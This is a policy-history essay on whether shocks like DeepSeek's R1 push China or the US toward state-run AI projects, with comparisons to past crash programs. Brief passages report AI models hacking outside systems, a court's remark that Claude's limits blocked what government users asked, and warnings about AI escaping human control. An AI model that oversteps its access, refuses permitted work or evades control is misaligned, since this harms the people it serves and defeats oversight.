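The May 2016 plan came only two months after the match, so the four agencies had probably started on it beforehand. The July list is harder to reconcile with the idea that the match shocked the state into action, because four months after AlphaGo's victory, Chinese officials chose their main technological priorities for the next 14 years and left AI out.

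AlphaGo may have helped change their minds by February, but so may the Obama administration's strategy for AI research, published in October 2016. Ding finds evidence that Chinese officials used American AI strategy as a reference point. Chinese technology companies had also been investing heavily in AI well before the state set any targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). AI would probably have become a higher priority for the state without AlphaGo, but more slowly.

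### What the 2017 plan promised

Most of the numerical targets in the New Generation AI Development Plan (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017) are for sales. Annual sales in the core AI industry were to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan (about $151 billion) by 2030. Sales in industries that use AI were to reach 10 trillion yuan. Ding estimates that meeting the 2020 target required tenfold growth in three years, or more than doubling every year. After that, growth of 21 percent a year would be enough to reach the 2030 target.

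*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) is a commentary by the plan's translators. In it, Rogier Creemers writes that the plan "is not a moonshot", because the American goal of landing a person on the Moon and bringing them back was simple and clear. The Chinese plan was closer to a wish list, covering hospital costs in an aging country, traffic, the conduct of civil servants, policing and military command. Some passages were there only to satisfy various ministries.

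In the same commentary, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argue that the science ministry was behind the plan. The ministry had been losing influence, and the plan gave it a new office and linked AI to nearly every program it ran. As Kingdon would expect, the ministry used a fashionable problem to promote what it already did. Triolo and Webster doubted that government scientists would lead Chinese AI, because private companies had the data and could pay for the best people, and they were right, at least about large language models.

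Elsa Kania, who wrote the last part of the commentary, took the plan more seriously as a bid for power. She pointed to its long-term research agenda, which included brain-inspired AI and machines that learn on their own, and to its aim of sharing advances between civilian and military laboratories. So the plan did fund research that might lead toward AGI, but as one part of a much wider program. The first topic in the megaproject's first call for proposals in 2020, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, is likewise a neural network modeled on the brain, with at least a million neurons, but the call's overall aim is the "deep integration" of AI with the economy and society.

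### What the plan cost

Beijing has not published a spending total for the 2017 plan. Ding found that state-backed funds had invested more than $1 billion in Chinese start-ups and increasingly favored AI and health care. The city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out, but Chinese local governments often raise less than they announce.

In 2019 two researchers at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, estimated with low to moderate confidence that the whole Chinese state had spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018. Google's parent company spent $21 billion on all its research and development that year. On these figures the plan was a real level 4 response, but the state was not outspending private companies, let alone paying for most of the work as the American government did for Apollo.

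### Who paid for DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. The company took no outside investment until June 2026, almost a year and a half after R1. It then raised more than 50 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion, at a valuation above $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang led the round himself to keep control and repeatedly told investors that he was still committed to AGI.

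State-backed investors first put money into DeepSeek in its second funding round, in the autumn of 2026. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joining the big technology companies. The new shareholders in the company register include two state-owned phone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The largest contributors were Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL, at about 9.6 percent of the round each. China Mobile and an arm of Citic Securities, a broker with a state-owned parent, followed with about 7.7 percent each.

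The second-round investors together hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. China Mobile's share of that is about 1.3 percent of the company (0.077 × 17.3), and China Mobile and Citic together hold 2.7 percent. Even if every investor in the round were acting for the government, the state would have bought less than a fifth of DeepSeek.

Share ownership is a poor guide to power over companies in China, though. Ding described in 2018 how the central government was using Communist Party committees and "special management shares" to gain influence over large technology companies without owning much of them. So although the funding record shows that the state did not pay for V3 or R1, it is much weaker evidence of whether DeepSeek could refuse an official request today.

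### Did Beijing coordinate the January 2025 releases?

Atalan, the CSIS analyst who rejected the Sputnik comparison, also suggested that R1 was part of a government operation. Before the Lunar New Year, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they said could match OpenAI's o1. Atalan considered the simultaneous releases "likely to be orchestrated by the Chinese government", but his only evidence is the timing.

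Moonshot AI released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting that day with Premier Li Qiang, who was collecting opinions on the government's annual report. So senior officials knew about DeepSeek a week before the sell-off on Wall Street.

But the companies had good reasons of their own to hurry. The Lunar New Year holiday began on 28 January, and most Chinese offices try to finish their work before it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had all shown early reasoning models in November 2024, two months after OpenAI previewed o1, so anyone following them could expect full versions around January. A laboratory that hears a rival is about to publish also has a reason to publish first.

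The cluster of releases is evidence of an order from Beijing only if it would have been much less likely without one. Suppose an order would have made the cluster certain, and the holiday and the rivalry would have given it a 50 percent chance without one. Seeing the cluster then doubles the odds of an order, so someone who had thought an order 10 percent likely should raise that to about 18 percent, which is well short of "likely". The 50 percent figure is a guess, but Atalan gives no reason to think the chance was much lower.

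### What officials did with DeepSeek's success

On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met the heads of private companies in Beijing. Liang attended, as did Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, and Jack Ma of Alibaba. Xi's government had spent several years bringing Ma's companies under control. Xi promised private firms fairer treatment and easier access to markets. The guests also included makers of cars, chips and animal feed, so the meeting was mainly about reviving private business in a weak economy rather than about AI. The invitation was a sign of favor for DeepSeek, but it came with no public instructions.

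Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained there. The reports about DeepSeek employees' passports, which Harris and Harris cite, followed in March. Neither the government nor DeepSeek has published such a rule, so the reports depend on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, officials had begun to regard DeepSeek's staff as a national asset. That would be a step toward the secrecy of a weapons project, but it would not show that the government was running the company.

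In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that the training kept failing and DeepSeek had to go back to Nvidia's, which delayed the model by months. That same month, officials were urging Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, which Washington had just allowed Nvidia to sell in China again. In September China's internet regulator told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

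Chinese officials accepted slower progress on models so that domestic chipmakers would have customers. A government that wanted to reach AGI first would presumably have told its companies to buy every good chip they could get. The officials' choice may have been preparation for a longer race in which China needs its own chips, but it is hard to reconcile with a crash program.

### State money and "AI Plus"

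DeepSeek had little influence on the creation of China's largest relevant funds. The government created its third and biggest semiconductor fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), in May 2024. It registered a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) on 17 January 2025, three days before R1 came out.

The venture capital guidance fund is the only measure that might have been a response to DeepSeek. Officials announced it in March 2025, six weeks after the market fall, and hoped to raise about $138 billion. But the fund also covers fields such as quantum technology and hydrogen, it runs for 20 years, and much of the money is supposed to come from local governments and private investors. Spread evenly, the total would be about $7 billion a year. America's four largest cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to *Competing AI strategies for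 the US and China* (Chan, 2026), a Brookings specialist's testimony to Congress.

The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 reused a slogan that Premier Li had introduced in March 2024, before most people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek. The policy aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. It calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It is not obvious how to measure this, but it is clearly a target for the use of AI, and a government could meet it with the models that already existed in 2025.

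DeepSeek did make the policy easier to carry out. In February 2025, hospitals, courts and city offices across China started installing its models, which were free and which they could run on their own computers. Local officials did this months before the State Council told them to. In the United States, the release mostly led to bans.

### The chip program and the five-year plan

China does have something close to a level 5 response in semiconductors. Chan calls it a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build a nearly self-sufficient supply chain. The latest five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the American-led controls. Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers, many of them with government support.

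The hardest task is to build a replacement for the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. According to *Reuters*, a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype. Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. Until then, Chinese factories have to etch small features with older machines in several passes, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest.

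Some of the results so far are substantial. Chinese chips had nearly 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held 90 percent or more before 2023. Huawei plans to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. These chips remain well behind Nvidia's best, so Huawei connects large numbers of them into systems that use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work.

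Chan traces the urgency to two American actions. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese chipmaker and kept ASML's best machines out of China. The Biden administration then restricted AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and again in 2023. Chan writes that these steps "sent shockwaves through China's party-state system". Like Sputnik, they sped up an existing effort. China had founded its main chipmakers by 2000 and adopted a plan to lead the industry in 2014.

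The strongest Chinese mobilization described here followed an embargo, and neither AlphaGo nor any American language model produced anything comparable. This makes sense, because an embargo takes away what a country's companies already depend on, while a rival's achievement only shows that something is possible. Washington's level 2 measures, meant as a cheap way to stay ahead, therefore helped bring about a much larger Chinese response. Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but perhaps to speed up Chinese chip development in the longer run. He was arguing for selective controls, so he had some reason to stress the drawbacks, but the dates support his view.

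### Is there a Chinese AGI project?

Chan told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He says they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and are racing at once for cheaper models, wider use, and better robots and vehicles. Very different Chinese and American observers agree with him. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di contrasts the American pursuit of the "singularity", the moment when machines surpass people, with a Chinese preference for specialized systems that earn money. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) describes officials intent on spreading AI through the economy in forms they can monitor and steer.

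The spending and organization of Chinese AI also fit the phrase "managed pluralism", from the subtitle of *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026), better than "national project". Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders on AI, planned to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while the four American cloud companies averaged more than $160 billion each in 2026. Chinese laboratories still compete for staff, customers and investors.

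Some evidence also supports the other reading. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI, though the term can also mean "general-purpose AI" and the Politburo may have meant only that. Since 2020 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, has pursued AGI by methods other than large language models. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to use the "new whole-nation system" for AI. The phrase recalls the program that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. But in the same session he emphasized chips, basic software and practical applications, and he set no date for AGI.

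Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than the government. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and thinks that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If that is right, they may see less reason than Aschenbrenner does for the state to take over AI development.

In July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference with a call to guide AI by "human wisdom and international consensus", according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that policymakers were already preparing for that risk. In November *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might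 develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Leaders who think AI could escape control might decide to build it first under their own supervision, or to go slower. The *Qiushi* article recommended neither, and some readers took it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

China publishes neither its military spending on AI nor the full cost of its megaprojects, which would settle whether it has started a national AI project. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told *Reuters* that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, but the evidence is not public. The Manhattan Project was secret, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that China has no such project.

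A hidden AGI project would still need a great many advanced chips and some of the country's best researchers. Chinese companies say they are short of the chips, and most of the well-known researchers still publish under their companies' names. A small secret program could exist, but one on the scale of the leading American laboratories would be hard to hide. Supplying it with chips would be even harder while officials were telling companies not to buy Nvidia's.

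## What decides whether a shock leads to a state project

Sputnik alone is a poor guide because people remember it for the effect it had. Four other cases give a fairer picture, and only one of them led quickly to a level 5 response, a government-directed project with a fixed technical goal.

| Event | American response | Level | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test, announced in September 1949 | Order to develop the hydrogen bomb | 5 | Four months |
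| The same test | Defense budget more than triples | 4 | About a year, after the Korean War had begun |
| Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, announced in October 1981 | Strategic Computing Initiative | 4, with some 5 | Two years |
| Chinese gains in computing and clean energy, which Barack Obama called a "Sputnik moment" in January 2011 | Goals that Congress mostly did not fund | 1 | None |
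| Chinese hypersonic missile test, reported in October 2021 | Larger budget request for similar American weapons | 4 | Five months |

This list probably still overstates how often shocks lead to state projects. Historians write about the first two events because the government reacted to them, and the list leaves out shocks that have been forgotten.

### The Soviet bomb, 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years before the date American intelligence analysts had thought most likely. An Air Force weather plane detected the fallout a few days later, and President Harry Truman told the public on 23 September.

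Since 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb. The Soviet test gave him and his allies a chance to push for it. The government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash program, and two of them called the weapon "an evil thing". Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950, after a meeting that reportedly lasted seven minutes, in which he asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb and was told that they could.

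Nobody yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. Calculations later in 1950 showed that Teller's design would not work, and he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find a better one until early 1951. The first full test followed in November 1952.

The Soviet test led officials to plan a wider military buildup, but the money came only after war began in Korea. On the day of the hydrogen bomb decision, Truman also ordered a review of American strategy. The resulting paper, NSC-68, reached him in April and called for a huge buildup. Instead of approving it, he asked what it would cost. Then, on 25 June 1950, North Korea invaded South Korea. Dean Acheson, his secretary of state, later said that Korea "came along and saved us". Truman had requested about $13.5 billion for defense in fiscal 1951, and Congress ended up providing about $48 billion.

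### Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1981

In October 1981, Japan's trade ministry told a conference in Tokyo that it would spend ten years developing computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. Japanese companies were already beating American ones in memory chips, so the announcement was easy to believe.

Two years later DARPA presented Congress with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was to cost $600 million over its first five years and eventually cost about $1 billion. Its managers had wanted to do much of this work anyway, and competition from Japan helped them win support for it. They promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle. These targets brought the program closer to level 5 than ARPA's first projects, but nobody had defined success for its larger aim, machine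 intelligence.

In 1985 the Army's test vehicle followed a kilometer of road at walking pace. Later versions went faster but had trouble with shadows and changing light. In the late 1980s new managers, who thought the agency had oversold AI, ended the vehicle program and moved money toward parallel supercomputers. By 1993 a broader federal program for high-performance computing had absorbed the initiative. Japan's project had ended a year earlier without producing the promised machines.

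This is the closest precedent for DeepSeek, since it also concerned AI and a commercial rival. It shows that the US government can put public money into AI after a foreign announcement, that such a program can fade within ten years, and that the rival may never have been as far ahead as it seemed.

### Obama in 2011 and the hypersonic test in 2021

Obama said in his State of the Union address on 25 January 2011, fourteen years before Andreessen's post about R1, "This is our generation's Sputnik moment." He mentioned that China had the world's fastest computer and its largest private solar research center. He asked for research spending at levels not seen since the space race, a million electric vehicles by 2015, and 80 percent of electricity from clean sources by 2035.

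Republicans had just won the House of Representatives on a promise to cut spending, and Obama proposed a five-year freeze on much of the domestic budget in the same speech. Congress capped that spending by law in August. Federal research funding was lower in 2013 than in 2010. No single event had frightened the public before Obama declared a "Sputnik moment."

The hypersonic test was a shock, at least to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2021, China launched a missile that flew around the world and released a glider. The glider flew at more than five times the speed of sound and came down about two dozen miles from its target. The *Financial Times* first reported the test in October. General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, said he did not know if it was quite a "Sputnik moment" but that it was "very close to that".

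The United States was already developing several hypersonic weapons. The Pentagon's next request for research on them, in March 2022, rose 24 percent, from $3.8 billion to $4.7 billion. The government created no new agency and started no crash program. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national shield against hypersonic and other missiles, later called Golden Dome. He wanted it working before the end of his term and put the cost at $175 billion. Golden Dome has most of the features of a level 5 project, but Trump ordered it more than three years after the test and had promised it in his campaign.

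On 27 January 2025, the day DeepSeek sank Nvidia's shares, President Trump signed an order starting a state project for missile defense and told the AI industry to compete harder.

### Testing the conditions

Six conditions might explain why some shocks lead to a state project. The table applies them to these cases and those from earlier sections. Many entries are judgment calls.

| Case | Direct military threat | Private firms would not pay | Proposal ready | Opposition gains from alarm | Visible finish | Second shock | Highest level |
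|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | 5 |
| Sputnik, 1957–58 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Moon landing, 1961 | Weak | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Fifth Generation, 1981–83 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | 4 |
| Obama's speech, 2011 | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Hypersonic test, 2021–22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | 4 |
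| DeepSeek and Kimi K3, 2025–26 | Weak | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | 2 |

**A direct military threat** makes a state project more likely, but it does not alone decide whether one follows. Kennedy chose the Moon landing even though it had little military use. The hypersonic test involved a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead, yet it led only to a somewhat larger budget. Even after the Soviet atomic bomb, general defense spending did not rise until a war began.

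**A task that private firms will not fund** looks more like a requirement. No company was going to pay for a hydrogen bomb or a Moon landing. The Strategic Computing Initiative counts against a strict version of this condition, since American companies were investing heavily in AI when it began. But it funded military uses those companies had neglected, and it did not reach level 5. The condition is not enough by itself, because private firms would not fund hypersonic missiles either.

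**Ready-made proposals** mattered less than Kingdon's work suggests, at least for the largest projects. The hydrogen bomb is the clearest counterexample, because Truman committed the country to it without a working design. But scientists and officials had discussed the idea for years, and laboratories and staff already existed, so an existing institution may matter more than a finished plan. Obama, by contrast, had plenty of proposals in 2011. Three weeks before his speech, Congress had even renewed a law that set higher targets for research spending.

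**An opposition that gains from alarm** explains 1957 well, when Lyndon Johnson's hearings pressured a reluctant president, but it explains the level 5 decisions poorly. McMahon, the senator who pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, belonged to Truman's own party. Kennedy did not need to be forced into a space race, though he may have felt bound by his earlier attacks on Eisenhower. In 2011 the president raised the alarm and the opposition gained by resisting him. An opposition can force a president to spend more, but in both level 5 projects the president had decided to compete.

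Both earlier projects had **a goal whose completion is visible**. The whole world could tell when a hydrogen bomb exploded or a crew landed on the Moon. But a visible goal also makes failure visible, as DARPA found with its slow vehicle. AGI has no such clear endpoint, because researchers disagree about which tests would prove it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". This blurs the endpoint further, because a government that already uses the name for all AI, including chatbots, would find it hard to announce a project to achieve it.

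**A second shock** may decide whether a state project starts. The best evidence is the Korean War, along with Gagarin's flight. But Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb without waiting for another Soviet surprise, unless one counts the Communist victory in China in autumn 1949. The main counterexample is Kimi K3, which was stronger for its time than R1 had been, yet Washington still responded mainly with restrictions. Korea and Gagarin's flight, however, differed in kind from what came before, since one was a war and the other put a person in orbit for the first time, while K3 was another good Chinese model.

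Both level 5 projects in the table combined a task that companies would not fund with a visible finish, and none of the other cases clearly had both. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because six conditions make fifteen possible pairs, and one of them could easily fit seven cases by luck. But both features also appear outside the table, in the Manhattan Project, the missile program that Eisenhower sped up after 1954, and China's effort to build its own machine for printing advanced chips. The first two had no public shock, so the nature of the task may matter more than the size of the shock.

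### The Pentagon and Anthropic

All the shocks in the table came from abroad, but Aschenbrenner expects the main trigger for a state project to be a leap in AI at home. Three episodes in 2026 give some idea of how the US government reacts when American companies have AI that it wants or fears.

The first was a contract dispute. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion.

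Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the law that the White House plans to use in *AI 2027* to take over data centers. How far that law reaches depends on what the government demands, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains:

- **Priority.** The government can move to the front of the queue for a product that a company already sells. This is routine.
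- **The same model on new terms.** The government could demand Claude without the contract's restrictions. It would argue that the product is unchanged, and Anthropic would argue that it sells no such product. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording slightly favors the government.
- **A different model.** The government could order Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards. That looks much more like demanding a new product, which the law does not clearly allow, and it might violate the company's freedom of speech.

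A national AGI project would need the government to direct what researchers build next, which is closer to forced retraining than to having government orders filled first. The law also lets the president allocate "facilities", so seizing data centers, as in *AI 2027*, may be easier to defend than commanding the people who use them. But the government has barely used its power to allocate resources since the Korean War, so nobody knows how the courts would respond.

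By the deadline the administration had apparently dropped the threat. According to a later Lawfare article, it chose a formal "supply chain risk" label and a government-wide ban instead. In March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one implies that the model is too risky to use and the other that it is too important to do without.

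The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. The majority noted that Claude's built-in limits had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

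The Pentagon wanted control over how it could use the model, and it stopped buying when it could not get that control. That demand is very different from wanting to build the model itself. A government preparing its own AGI project would have had good reason to keep working with a leading laboratory.

The politics also differed from 1957, when Johnson accused Eisenhower of doing too little. The Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim instead accused the administration of trying to take too much power over a company. In the *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, they attacked the threat and said Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to mobilize industry in emergencies, not for this purpose.

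### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Aschenbrenner imagined that a demonstration of an AI breaking into critical systems unaided might lead the government to step in. Something close to this happened in 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked outside systems. Executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Basu describes.

The government was already looking at new models before their release. On 5 May several leading developers agreed to give CAISI early access, and Trump's order on voluntary evaluations followed in June. Officials had shelved an earlier draft of the order over worries that it would slow innovation, according to a summary by the consultancy EY.

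The hacking led to a further step, but a small one. On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". On 3 December the White House said the companies would have internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the month.

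The accord sets up fairly weak oversight, and the companies do most of it themselves. After a frightening demonstration, Washington asked them to hire auditors. The accord offers no public money for AI development and sets no technical goal. It does mention possible future "laws or regulations", and Amodei called it only "a start", so a later government could build something stricter on it.

The hacking may not have been frightening enough to start a state project, because nobody died and no vital system failed. It therefore tests only a mild version of Aschenbrenner's forecast. But the forecast becomes harder to test if every scare that does not start a project is later judged too small.

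### The NSA and the cryptography pause

The cryptography episode of December 2026 comes closest to what the race scenarios describe. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The models had not broken encryption, but the companies thought it was plausible that they could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American ones, asked the companies to pause.

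How fully they complied is unclear. Unnamed sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, that Google nearly stopped its work in November, and that OpenAI paused too. VandeHei is less sure that all of them paused. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had each found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that there was no immediate threat.

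The NSA was also considering rules that might require people in the AI industry to have government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, give the agency a first look at important findings, and prevent ordinary customers from searching for weaknesses. It was not clear whether the rules would be legally binding or who would enforce them. If binding, they would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the spread of strong encryption.

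Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, called this "nationalising" research and said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The word partly fits, because the government would decide who may do the work and who may see the results. But state mobilization means speeding a technology up, and the NSA asked the companies to stop. Officials tried to contain a domestic advance, which set the US back in its race with China. One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two thirds of the American lead in this one field.

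VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name his sources or the models. If he is right, Washington already had much more influence over AI companies than the one-page accord suggests, and was using it to slow some of their work.

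### The best case that a later shock would start a project

The strongest argument for expecting a national AI project is that the necessary conditions are developing, as they did for Apollo before 1961. The government tests unreleased models, has intelligence staff who understand them, and may soon decide who can work on the most sensitive research. The atomic bomb followed a similar path, with secrecy coming before the state project. American physicists agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on uranium fission, and the Army took over the work in 1942.

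The cryptography pause could develop in the same way. Suppose China keeps working on AI codebreaking while American companies wait for permission. Officials could let the companies resume, or decide that the work is too important to stop and too dangerous to leave to private firms. In the second case, a secret NSA program would be the obvious answer. It would have a military purpose, no private competitor, and results visible at least to the people running it. It would be a level 5 project in cryptography, not a national AGI project, but it would give the government experience directing frontier AI research.

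Security concerns could also increase state involvement in AI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that companies may be unable to protect their models from a determined foreign state without government help. A major theft could make this help seem urgent, and the government might attach conditions to it.

The delay is not yet unusual either. Kennedy chose the Moon three years and seven months after Sputnik. The same interval after the DeepSeek alarm ends in September 2028, within the period in which Aschenbrenner expects a project. The hydrogen bomb decision also shows how quickly a president can act against expert advice once he believes the other side will go ahead. A February 2025 commentary in Project Syndicate did draw the level 5 conclusion from R1, calling for a public-private mobilization "on the scale of the Manhattan Project" to keep the democracies ahead.

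Private money, the biggest obstacle to a state project, could also run out. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the leading laboratories may never earn a lasting profit. Their models are expensive to train, lose their value within months, and compete with Chinese models that cost nothing to download. If the companies fail, Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn their research arms into something like national laboratories and run their data centers like public utilities. A market crash followed by a Chinese breakthrough would meet two conditions that DeepSeek did not. Companies could no longer pay for the work, and the laboratories would be for sale when the alarm came.

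Public ownership has other supporters. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and share the proceeds through a national fund. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that 50 percent was too much but that he liked the general idea (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). Trump spoke of "a partnership with the American public". His administration had already taken a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, so government ownership of part of a technology company no longer shocks Republicans as it once would have.

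### The best case against

These calls for public ownership have little to do with a race to AGI. Senator Sanders wants the wealth shared more widely. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want useful, open models, and they describe replacing people with AGI as a "fanciful and anti-social goal". If Congress adopted their plan, the United States would have state-run AI laboratories that did not try to build AGI. A shareholder with a 10 percent stake also doesn't direct a company's research.

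Buying both Anthropic and OpenAI would also cost the government at least $3.4 trillion at the valuations they were hoping for in the autumn of 2026. According to Basu, Anthropic hoped for more than $2 trillion and OpenAI for about $1.4 trillion. The total is roughly eleven times what the government committed to civilian space research and development during the Moon program. The government could instead pay the companies to work under its direction, but in 2026 they had plenty of private money and little reason to accept.

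In all three episodes of 2026, officials also found easier measures than a state project. They dropped a supplier, asked for auditors and requested a pause. The companies mostly cooperated, which makes a takeover less necessary. Altman told a podcast run by Andreessen's firm that the government was right to decide how sensitive work on encryption should proceed. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military judge, who observes that holding a power in reserve is sometimes enough to get a result "without invoking the law". A president who can get most of what he wants by asking will not want to take on the cost and blame of running the laboratories.

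A bigger scare might lead to more government control without changing what the control is for. Officials alarmed by a rival's success want to go faster, but officials alarmed by their own country's AI, as they were in 2026, may want to slow it down or restrict access to it. Race scenarios tend to assume that both kinds of fear lead to the same project. The hydrogen bomb is the best evidence for that view, since Truman thought the weapon terrible but ordered it anyway because the Soviet Union might build one. But he had no practical way to stop the Soviet program, while the US government in 2026 could still restrict China's supply of chips and was also talking to Beijing.

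Political division makes a large project harder, but a president who wanted one, and could say exactly what it should build, would probably find the votes to begin. *Welcome to the Everything Race*, a 2025 essay in Arena Magazine, doubts that a country as polarized as today's United States could mobilize as it did after Sputnik. This is the weakest argument on this side. Americans in 1957 were bitterly divided over segregation, and Congress still passed an education act that had failed for years. Congress also agreed to fund semiconductors in 2022.
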